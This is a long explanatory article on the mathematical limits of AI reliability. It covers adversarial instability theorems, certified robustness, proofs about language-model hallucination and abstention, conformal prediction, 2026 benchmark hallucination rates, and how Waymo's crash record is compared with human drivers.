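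It is less clear how much this explains about photographs. With 1,000 stripes, the narrowest is about a millionth wide, so even the stable network tolerates only changes of less than a millionth in x₁. The ImageNet test allows changes of about 0.016, and people still recognise the pictures. The theorem does not show that a network of practical size must fail at that scale. Developers also tend to use larger networks when they have more data, whereas the theorem keeps the architecture fixed while the data grows. The mechanism is more convincing than the bound, because Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had found in 2019 that real image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can reverse, and training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

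Bastounis and colleagues write that the instability can be overcome, but only with a change of methodology. Their stable network, whose architecture depends on the data, shows one direction for that change.

### Networks that no algorithm can find

Even if a good network exists, training may be unable to find it. Another theorem in the same paper covers training sets for which a network with the lowest possible loss exists. It shows that no training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can guarantee a probability above 1/2 of avoiding clearly wrong outputs on every such training set.

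The difficulty is that the algorithm can read only finitely many digits of each coordinate, although it can read as many as it needs. In the stripes example, if δ is exactly zero, there is no clue, and every network of the fixed size must get some points wrong. If δ is positive but smaller than the last digit read, a network exists that fits all the points. The two training sets look identical up to that digit, yet the best networks for them have different outputs. The algorithm has to stop reading at some point, and then it can do no better than guess.

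This is a weak obstacle for ordinary photographs, because their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which a computer stores exactly, although its calculations still involve rounding. The theorem matters more for scientific measurements, where the true value is a real number that a file can only store approximately.

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen studied such a case in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2022), which covers inverse problems such as reconstructing an image of a patient's body from MRI scanner signals. For any whole number K above 2, they describe well-behaved problems for which an excellent network exists but no training algorithm can compute one correct to K digits with probability above 1/2. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but the amount of training data it needs has no upper limit. Reaching K − 2 digits takes little data.

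For problems that meet suitable conditions, they also construct networks and prove them stable. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so each further correct digit requires about the same number of extra layers. The University of Cambridge, where Colbrook and Hansen worked, summarized the overall result as showing that algorithms can compute stable and accurate networks only in specific cases.

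Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician at LMU Munich, and colleagues found a related limit in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022). No single training algorithm on a digital computer can work for every inverse problem of a given size, because that would require calculating the correct reconstruction in every case, which digital computers cannot do. In *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, Kutyniok concludes that no training on digital hardware can guarantee a given accuracy for these tasks, and suggests that truly reliable AI may need analog hardware, such as chips modelled on neurons.

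The suggestion relies on a Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an idealised computer that handles real numbers exactly. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved that their barrier applies to that machine too, assuming its training data contain small errors. Real analog devices are noisy, so it is doubtful that they would escape the barrier. Requiring one algorithm to solve every problem is also a severe demand. A hospital needs an algorithm for its own scanner, and Kutyniok and colleagues accept that a suitable one may exist for a single fixed problem.

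*The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) shows that barriers of this kind also affect linear programming, which network verifiers use. When the input is inexact, there are classes of linear programs for which no algorithm can always find the solution to K digits. An algorithm can find K − 1 digits but may take arbitrarily long, and it can find K − 2 digits quickly. Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, depended on solving a great many linear programs with inexact input, but the ones it needed were solvable. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić also find that for several standard reconstruction methods, the barrier is at about the level of the measurement noise, where extra digits would have little meaning.

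### Two networks with almost the same weights

The 2021 theorem leaves open whether a better architecture would cure the instability. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that choosing the right architecture is not enough, because a stable and an unstable network can have the same architecture, fit all the data perfectly and have weights that differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

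In two dimensions, the construction is a square whose four corners lie on a circle. The corners have label 1. The points with label 0 lie elsewhere on the circle, outside a slightly larger square. One network draws its boundary exactly along the small square and counts the boundary as inside. The other draws its boundary between the two squares. Both classify every example correctly, so their loss is zero on any training or test set. But if a corner moves slightly in a random direction, it stays inside the small square only if both coordinates move inwards, which has a probability of 1/4. With n coordinates the probability is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million for n = 20. When n is large, almost any small move therefore changes the first network's answer, while the second network's answer stays the same for all moves up to a fixed size.

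The instability affects nearly half the data. For M examples and any q below 1/2, the probability that at least (1/2 − q)M of them, rounded down, are unstable for the first network is at least 1 − exp(−2q²M). With 10,000 examples and q = 0.02, at least 4,800 are unstable with a probability of at least about 99.97 per cent.

The two networks have the same weights and differ only in the constants that their units add to the weighted sums. These constants differ by κε/(2√n), where ε sets the gap between the squares and κ scales the whole hidden layer. Shrinking κ brings the constants as close together as one wants without changing either network's answers, because the answers depend only on the sign of the final sum. This closeness is partly an effect of scale, since the hidden layer's weights and constants all shrink together. For ReLU units, the constants still differ by a proportion of ε/2,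 or 5 per cent when ε is 0.1. But a loss function that depends only on the answers on the examples has the same value for both networks, and a penalty on large weights doesn't help distinguish them.

Suppose, then, that a tester goes beyond accuracy and checks that the network is stable around every example. Now move k of the 2ⁿ corners slightly outwards, so that they lie exactly on the second network's boundary. An example drawn from the distribution is one of these bad corners with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, and all M examples miss them with probability

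(1 − k/2ⁿ⁺¹)ᴹ.

For n = 20, k = 1 and M = 10,000, the probability that the network passes every check is about 0.995, but it still has a one in 2,097,152 chance of being unstable on a future input.

That shows sampling cannot justify a claim of "always", but it does not contradict the statistical bounds. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean checks support an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The true rate is about 600 times lower than that limit, but nearly 500 times higher than the engineers' baseline of one in a billion. When n is as large as it is for a photograph, random sampling would practically never find a lone bad corner, which is dangerous because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

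The distributions are artificial. Random noise here flips the unstable network's answer almost every time, whereas real image classifiers usually withstand random noise and fail under deliberately chosen changes. A tester would find the fault within minutes by adding a little noise to the corners. Bastounis and colleagues say that adversarial training could in principle remove it, though checking every point around every example may take too much computation when n is large. They call for learning methods that make assumptions about the world instead of having to handle any distribution.

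### Guarantees from random noise

Deliberately adding noise has been the most successful way to obtain a guarantee for large image classifiers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established this method, called randomized smoothing, in its present form in 2019. It works with any classifier f. To classify a picture x, the method makes many copies of x, adds independent random noise to every brightness value in each copy, runs f on all the copies and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

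Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most frequent answer, A, on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the answer A for every picture within a distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16.

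The formula works because moving the picture slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. For any f, a move of length r cannot lower the share of votes for A below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves A with at least 91 per cent of the votes, and A's share can't fall to one half until the move reaches 1.16. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside f, so smoothing avoids the difficulty that exact verifiers have with large networks.

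Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, ran 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certificate is wrong. With these settings and σ = 0.5, the radius cannot exceed about 1.6, even if all 10,000 votes agree. Lowering the chance of a wrong certificate to one in a billion would reduce that maximum only to about 1.4 with the same 10,000 copies, whereas supporting a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion trials. The tester creates the noise and knows its distribution, so the usual worry about unrepresentative samples does not arise.

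The smoothed classifier of 2019 classified 49 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly with a certificate at radius 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues reached 71 per cent by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of the classifier. They used ready-made networks with no further training. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and report 74 per cent at radius 0.5, 64 per cent at radius 1 and 29 per cent at radius 3. In their comparison, the 2022 method with some further training reached 68 per cent at radius 0.5. Their test used only 100 ImageNet pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points by Hoeffding's bound, so part of the gain from 68 to 74 could be luck.

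Another approach avoids sampling. Suppose a network answers yes or no according to the sign of its output f(x), and moving the input by a distance r can never change the output by more than K·r. Then the answer is certain to stay the same within a distance of |f(x)|/K, and a single run is enough to calculate that distance. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid K, but usually one too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore uses layers that cannot stretch distances, which keeps K at 1. Its largest network has two billion weights, many times more than the largest in the verification competition. It classified 57.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, and 41.2 per cent correctly with a certificate at radius 0.14. For a version trained for radius 1, the figures were 41.0 and 22.4 per cent. Networks whose certificates have no chance of error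 are therefore currently much less accurate than smoothed ones.

Smoothing does not refute the instability theorems. It is the kind of change in method that Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić asked for, because the final answer comes from a vote over noisy copies and not from one run of a fixed network. It would fail on their narrow stripes, since any noise wider than a stripe blurs the labels together. Smoothing can also make a bad network's answers stable without making them right. In the example of the corners and squares, nearly all noisy copies of a corner fall outside the small square, so the smoothed version of the unstable network would misclassify the corners, and accuracy would drop from 100 per cent to about 50.

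The same conflict between noise and detail appears in real pictures. A larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. For the 2025 classifier, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 79 per cent at σ = 0.5 to 68 per cent at σ = 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary from picture to picture, which is meant to ease this conflict. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because a car cannot run a large network 10,000 times for each camera frame. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to produce certificates faster.

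The radii also allow only small changes to a picture. Turning one pixel from black to white is a move of √3, or 1.73, which is more than 1.16. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 brightness values, a radius of 1.16 allows each to move by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The test for adversarially trained networks allows four steps everywhere, a distance of up to 6.1. The 62 per cent for adversarial training and the 64 per cent for smoothing at radius 1 therefore measure different things. The adversarial training figure covers much larger changes spread over the picture, but it was tested against only four known attacks.

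A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a lorry for a bridge, the formula will certify the mistake. The changes a certificate covers are defined by distance, while people judge pictures by what they show. Fog or a slight turn of the camera changes almost every pixel. *Position* (2025) is subtitled "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", and a sticker on a road sign illustrates why. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each brightness value by half its range moves the picture by a distance of 43.

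## Language models that must answer every question

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A language model can write anything, and when it lacks the answer to a question it often writes something that merely looks right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe asking three popular models in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. (The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

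A hallucination is a definite answer that is plausible but false. Researchers have given two arguments that no improvement will eliminate hallucinations. One is statistical and concerns facts that a model could not have learned from its training data. The other comes from the theory of computation and concerns questions that no program can always answer correctly. News reports often treat the two as one, but they rest on different assumptions and imply different remedies.

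### Facts that appear only once

A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict text from a huge collection. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model with a desirable property called calibration will generate falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true.

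A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model is calibrated if, when we group together all the statements to which it gives a certain probability, the group makes up the same share of real text as of the model's own output. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it minimises their loss. If a model gave some group of texts too much probability overall, scaling down the probabilities of the whole group would reduce its loss.

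A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can learn only the birthdays that appear in its training data. If the statements about birthdays in that data are put in random order, the last one gives a new fact exactly when that fact occurs only once in the data. The chance that the last statement is new therefore equals the share of statements whose fact occurs once, and the chance that the next statement will be new is almost the same. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 20 per cent of the statements give facts that occur only once, about 20 per cent of future statements will contain a birthday that is not in the data.

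A calibrated model reproduces this share, so about 20 per cent of the birthdays it generates will be absent from its training data. A human author has usually looked up an unfamiliar birthday before writing it down, but the model can only pick one of 365 dates, so nearly all of these picks will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question occurs only once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

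error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has (364 for birthdays) and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With s = 20 per cent and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least about 18 per cent minus δ. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 8 per cent, and with 10,000 it is useless. The bound can't be much improved for large N, because there is a calibrated algorithm with an error rate that is at most slightly above s.

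This follows from a more general result, that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can be used to classify statements by accepting as true those to which it gives more than a certain probability. If half of the statements it classifies are true and half are random falsehoods, then, apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false output is at least twice its classification error rate. So if it classifies statements about some kind of fact no better than a coin flip, nearly everything it generates of that kind will be false.

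Some errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before it answers, correctly counted one. Although a better model can fix counting errors, no model can work out a person's birthday if it has never been given the date.

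The theorem explains less than people often suppose. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so the bound for them is zero, and models indeed rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned in several places, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be to blame. Their original framework also defines truth in a peculiar way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, by this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia.

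Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A program could look up a fixed set of questions in a table, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly, so the theorem does not apply to it. Developers also train base models further before releasing them, which makes them hallucinate less and leaves them less well calibrated.

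### Exams that reward guessing

Released models still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who selects models by these scores will tend to select models that guess.

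Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80 per cent sure then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

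In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When each question came with a stated penalty of 1 point for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

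This shows that ordinary scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but not that scoring is the main reason models hallucinate. Another result suggests that changing the scoring rules isn't enough. The models abstained more often as the announced penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Truths that contradict the program

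Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion, which covers every language model that a computer can run, however it was trained. They list the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then they define the correct answer to each question to differ from certain models' answers. If the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ from h₁'s, and so on, every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, then h₅, for example, is wrong on s₅ and every later question.

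The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers based on what the models answer. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) objects that any system will fail in a world arranged to contradict it. He adds that the theorem allows only one correct answer per question, so even "I don't know" counts as a mistake.

The first objection does not apply to the halting problem, because whether a program stops does not depend on who is answering. By Turing's argument, a system that must always answer yes or no when asked whether a program stops cannot always be right. It must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if there were only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them all with a list.

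Being wrong on infinitely many questions may still not matter much, because, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, those questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that question i comes up with probability 1/2ⁱ. A system that gets the first 30 questions right and all the others wrong has an error rate of only about one in a billion.

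They prove that some training method can bring the error rate as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are, given enough training data. The data must include correct answers, and its questions must come from the same distribution as those people will ask the model. The method is to memorise the data. This works because there are only finitely many short questions, so a large enough collection will contain nearly all of those that people are likely to ask, and very long questions are rare.

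This is impractical as a recipe. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the amount of data the proof requires grows at the same exponential rate. Suzuki and colleagues accept this and say that needing so much data is unavoidable without assumptions about language. They aim only to show, and do show, that the infinity in the theorem of Xu and colleagues cannot explain the errors people see in practice. But without knowing something about how often long questions come up, a developer can't tell in advance how much data will be enough, and so can't use the result to promise a particular error rate.

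Bowen Xu accepts the result for cases where the future resembles the training data, but argues that a general-purpose system cannot assume it will. His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. This is another case of distribution shift, a problem that people also face and that would affect a second model trained to catch the first one's errors.

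### What abstention changes

None of this shows that a system must give false answers, because it could decline to answer. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The remaining question is how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong.

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies systems that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to yes-or-no questions. Such a system is sound if every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct. It covers a set of questions if it answers "yes" or "no" to each one. A system that always abstains is sound but covers no questions.

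A variation on Turing's argument shows that no program can be a sound system that abstains only on questions that are truly unsettled. Let F be a sound system that always replies, even if only to abstain, and let D be a program that takes the text of any program P and asks F, "Does P output 'yes' when it receives its own text?" If F replies "yes", D outputs "no". If F replies "no" or abstains, D outputs "yes".

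When D runs on its own text, it outputs the opposite of any "yes" or "no" that F gives to the question about D, so either answer is wrong. A sound F must therefore abstain. D then outputs "yes", so the question has a definite answer, which anyone can find by running D. Another system could give that answer, but it would have to abstain on a question constructed in the same way for that system.

Imamura's version concerns mathematical statements. In any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a refutation and some have neither. No program that always stops can answer "yes" to all the provable statements and "no" to all the refutable ones. A program that searches for a proof and a refutation at the same time will eventually find one if either exists, but otherwise it will search forever and never abstain. With a time limit it always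 stops, but it misses proofs and refutations that take too long to find.

The limit doesn't apply to some kinds of question. A program can settle every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication, and every statement in the elementary algebra of real numbers. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a system has to abstain in everyday use. The question about D is very odd, and a system could answer nearly everything people actually ask without meeting a question like it.

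### One problem in different words

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) describe a limit related to how problems are worded, which appears even where some program can solve every problem in a collection. They use the term "consistent reasoning" for giving the right answer to every wording of a problem. For example, if John is 178 centimetres tall and Lisa is 179, people will answer that Lisa is taller whichever of them the text mentions first.

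In the main example, a patient needs a total chemotherapy dose of 1 in the shortest possible time, using two treatments with dosage rates a₁ and a₂ per second. With a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, she should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split of the dose is equally good. The wordings differ in how they describe the numbers, so one half can appear as "1/2", as "0.5", or as a computer program that prints 0.5000… or 0.4999… without end.

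The paradox has five parts:

1. If each problem has only one wording, some program answers them all correctly. It can compare the digits of the two rates until it finds a difference. That would never end if the rates were equal, but the collection has only one such problem, so the programmer can store the answer for its single wording.
2. A program that accepts every wording and always answers is wrong infinitely often. There are now infinitely many ways to describe the equal rates, too many to store. Someone who has the program's code can write a question that contains a copy of it. The rates in this question agree digit after digit until the copy gives an answer, and then differ in whichever way makes that answer wrong.
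3. Detecting these errors is harder than solving the problems. Even a checker with access to a correct solution will sometimes fail, since a problem may have several correct solutions. Adding randomness doesn't help, because no checker can be right with a probability above 1/2 on every input.
4. A program may be correct on a whole family of questions and yet include an answer that no program can prove. An answer that the programmer has stored, for instance, can be right without any argument behind it.
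5. A program that is allowed to give up can accept every wording and never be wrong. It works until a time limit and then replies either "I know", with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". Any problem with a single solution gets an answer if the limit is long enough, while the problem with equal rates always gets "I don't know".

Every system that is never wrong divides questions into those it will answer, given enough time, and those it never will. Bastounis and colleagues call this division its "I don't know" function, which is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. In the dosage example, no program can calculate the function beforehand, because it would have to recognise equal rates in every description. The system can only attempt the question, and more time may change "I don't know" into "I know", but never the reverse. A trustworthy system must therefore give up at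 some point, since it cannot test in advance which questions it will answer.

The paradox is a small threat to everyday arithmetic. If the rates are ordinary fractions or decimals, a program can compare them exactly, so the paradox does not affect the question about Lisa and John. The questions that cause failure can also be enormous. The paper's method produces one about as long as the system's program, plus at most 3,300 characters of MATLAB code. For a model with a trillion weights, that is more than a trillion characters. Bastounis and colleagues note that shorter questions of this kind exist and that the part of the code that handles arithmetic is enough to construct one, but a hospital is unlikely to come across a long or short one by accident.

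### Which systems the theorems cover

The results about computation apply to anything a computer can run. Imamura's proof depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network, a set of logical rules or a mixture. A new way of learning that achieved real understanding would face the same limits. So would people, if human minds are computable. A mathematician who had to answer yes or no to every question about whether a program stops would sometimes be wrong too. In practice, mathematicians avoid this by saying "I don't know". These theorems are therefore not a reason to replace present methods.

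The statistical theorem is narrower because it applies only to calibrated predictors of text, and a system with a different aim can fall outside it. Every learner is still limited by the information it has. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in its data, it must guess, abstain or look the date up.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, offers a theorem that depends on what happens inside the model. It models an answer as the outcome of a competition between components that each hold part of the knowledge. Under certain conditions, such as disagreement between the components, the combined answer carries more confidence than the components jointly justify. Karpowicz notes that this does not make the answer false. The paper also distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether it is supported. A program may be able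 to check whether an answer follows from a given set of documents, but the answer can still be false if the documents are wrong.

### A stated chance of being wrong

Soundness allows no errors, which is a stricter guarantee than most users need. Conformal prediction, which produced the sets of labels for the fox squirrel pictures, lets users choose an error rate α and can be combined with abstention. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing it in the late 1990s.

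The method needs n questions with known answers, which it uses for calibration, and a score that says how badly an answer fits a question. Any score will do, including one from a neural network that nobody understands. Work out the score of the correct answer to each calibration question, and let q be the kth smallest of these n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new question X, the set C(X) contains every possible answer with a score of at most q. If Y is the correct answer, then

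P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof needs one assumption, that the n + 1 questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have come is equally likely. The score for the new question is then as likely to rank first as second, third or last, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 999 calibration questions and α = 0.05, k is 950. (Statisticians call 1 − α the coverage, but it concerns how often the set contains the truth and not how many questions the system answers.)

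A system that answers only when C(X) contains exactly one answer, and otherwise abstains, can be wrong only if the set has missed the correct answer. It therefore gives wrong answers to at most a share α of all questions. Nobody can list every possible answer to an open-ended question, so language models need a variation of this method. In 2024 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed measuring how well a model's repeated answers to the same question agree, and using calibration data to decide how much agreement to require before it answers.

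The guarantee is easy to misread because it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. With α = 0.05, a system that answers only a tenth of its questions could be wrong on half of the ones it answers. The limit is also an average, so the errors may be concentrated in one subject, such as medicine. The guarantee also depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which fails if people begin to ask about new events or pick questions to cause errors.

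Like testing, this method needs a very large amount of data when the target error rate is very low. If α is one in a billion and there are fewer than 999,999,999 calibration questions, k is larger than n. There is then no kth smallest score, so the method must put every possible answer in the set, and the system always abstains.

### How often models are wrong in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right.

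Scores have risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on it, with 79 per cent of answers right and a net score of 67. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of wrong answers, about 12 per cent. The same subtraction works for two leading models on the older version of the test.

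| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | older | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | older | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Most of the improvement comes from greater knowledge. The share of questions on which the models abstained or were partly right has hardly changed. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This rate was about 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 73 for Fable 5.1 and 57 for Fable 5.2. So when the best model of late 2026 does not produce the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

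Other models abstain much more readily. Two versions of Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 per cent. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that always abstained would score zero.

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent. That may suit low-stakes questions, but a pharmacist would want a higher threshold. If Fable 5.2 gave the same answers under a threshold of 75 per cent, where each error subtracts 3 points, its score would drop from 67 to about 43. At 90 per cent, with each error subtracting 9 points, it would score about −29, while a model that never answered would score 0.

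## Driverless cars and software agents judged by their record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with no one at the wheel, although nobody has proved that a driverless car is safe or written a mathematical specification of safe driving on a city street. The main public evidence for the cars' safety is a count of miles and crashes. They are the best example so far of a learned system that people trust on its record.

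### How many miles are enough

In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. If they kill nobody, the distance needed at 95 per cent confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles,

which is the rule of three again. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take twelve and a half years.

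A real fleet will sooner or later be involved in a death, and demonstrating its safety then takes more miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they are safer, and 215 billion if they are only 5 per cent safer. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate.

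*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the miles only add to confidence they already have. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that their car is ten times safer than a human driver, and the alternative is that it is ten times more dangerous. After 30 million miles without a death, they can be 99.6 per cent sure. But if the alternative is a car only 20 per cent more dangerous than a human driver, the same miles raise their confidence only to about 93 per cent. Road testing can therefore rule out a very dangerous car much sooner than a slightly dangerous one. The message concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

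Reliability is much harder to demonstrate through testing for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

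They also examined the shortcut of extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running it.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

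The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explain the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They calculate the human crash rate by dividing crashes in police records by the miles people drove. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, they give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo's crashes come from reports it must file under a federal order. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

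The least certain step is the correction for crashes that people never report. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction would fall to about 74 per cent. The comparison of crashes in which an airbag went off has no such correction, and Waymo's rate there is also 82 per cent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. No plausible correction seems likely to eliminate these advantages.

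The size of the reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96 per cent fewer than the 404 expected, and 88 rear-end crashes, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected. The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the figures don't measure how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. None of the cities has much snow, and the method doesn't adjust for the time of day.

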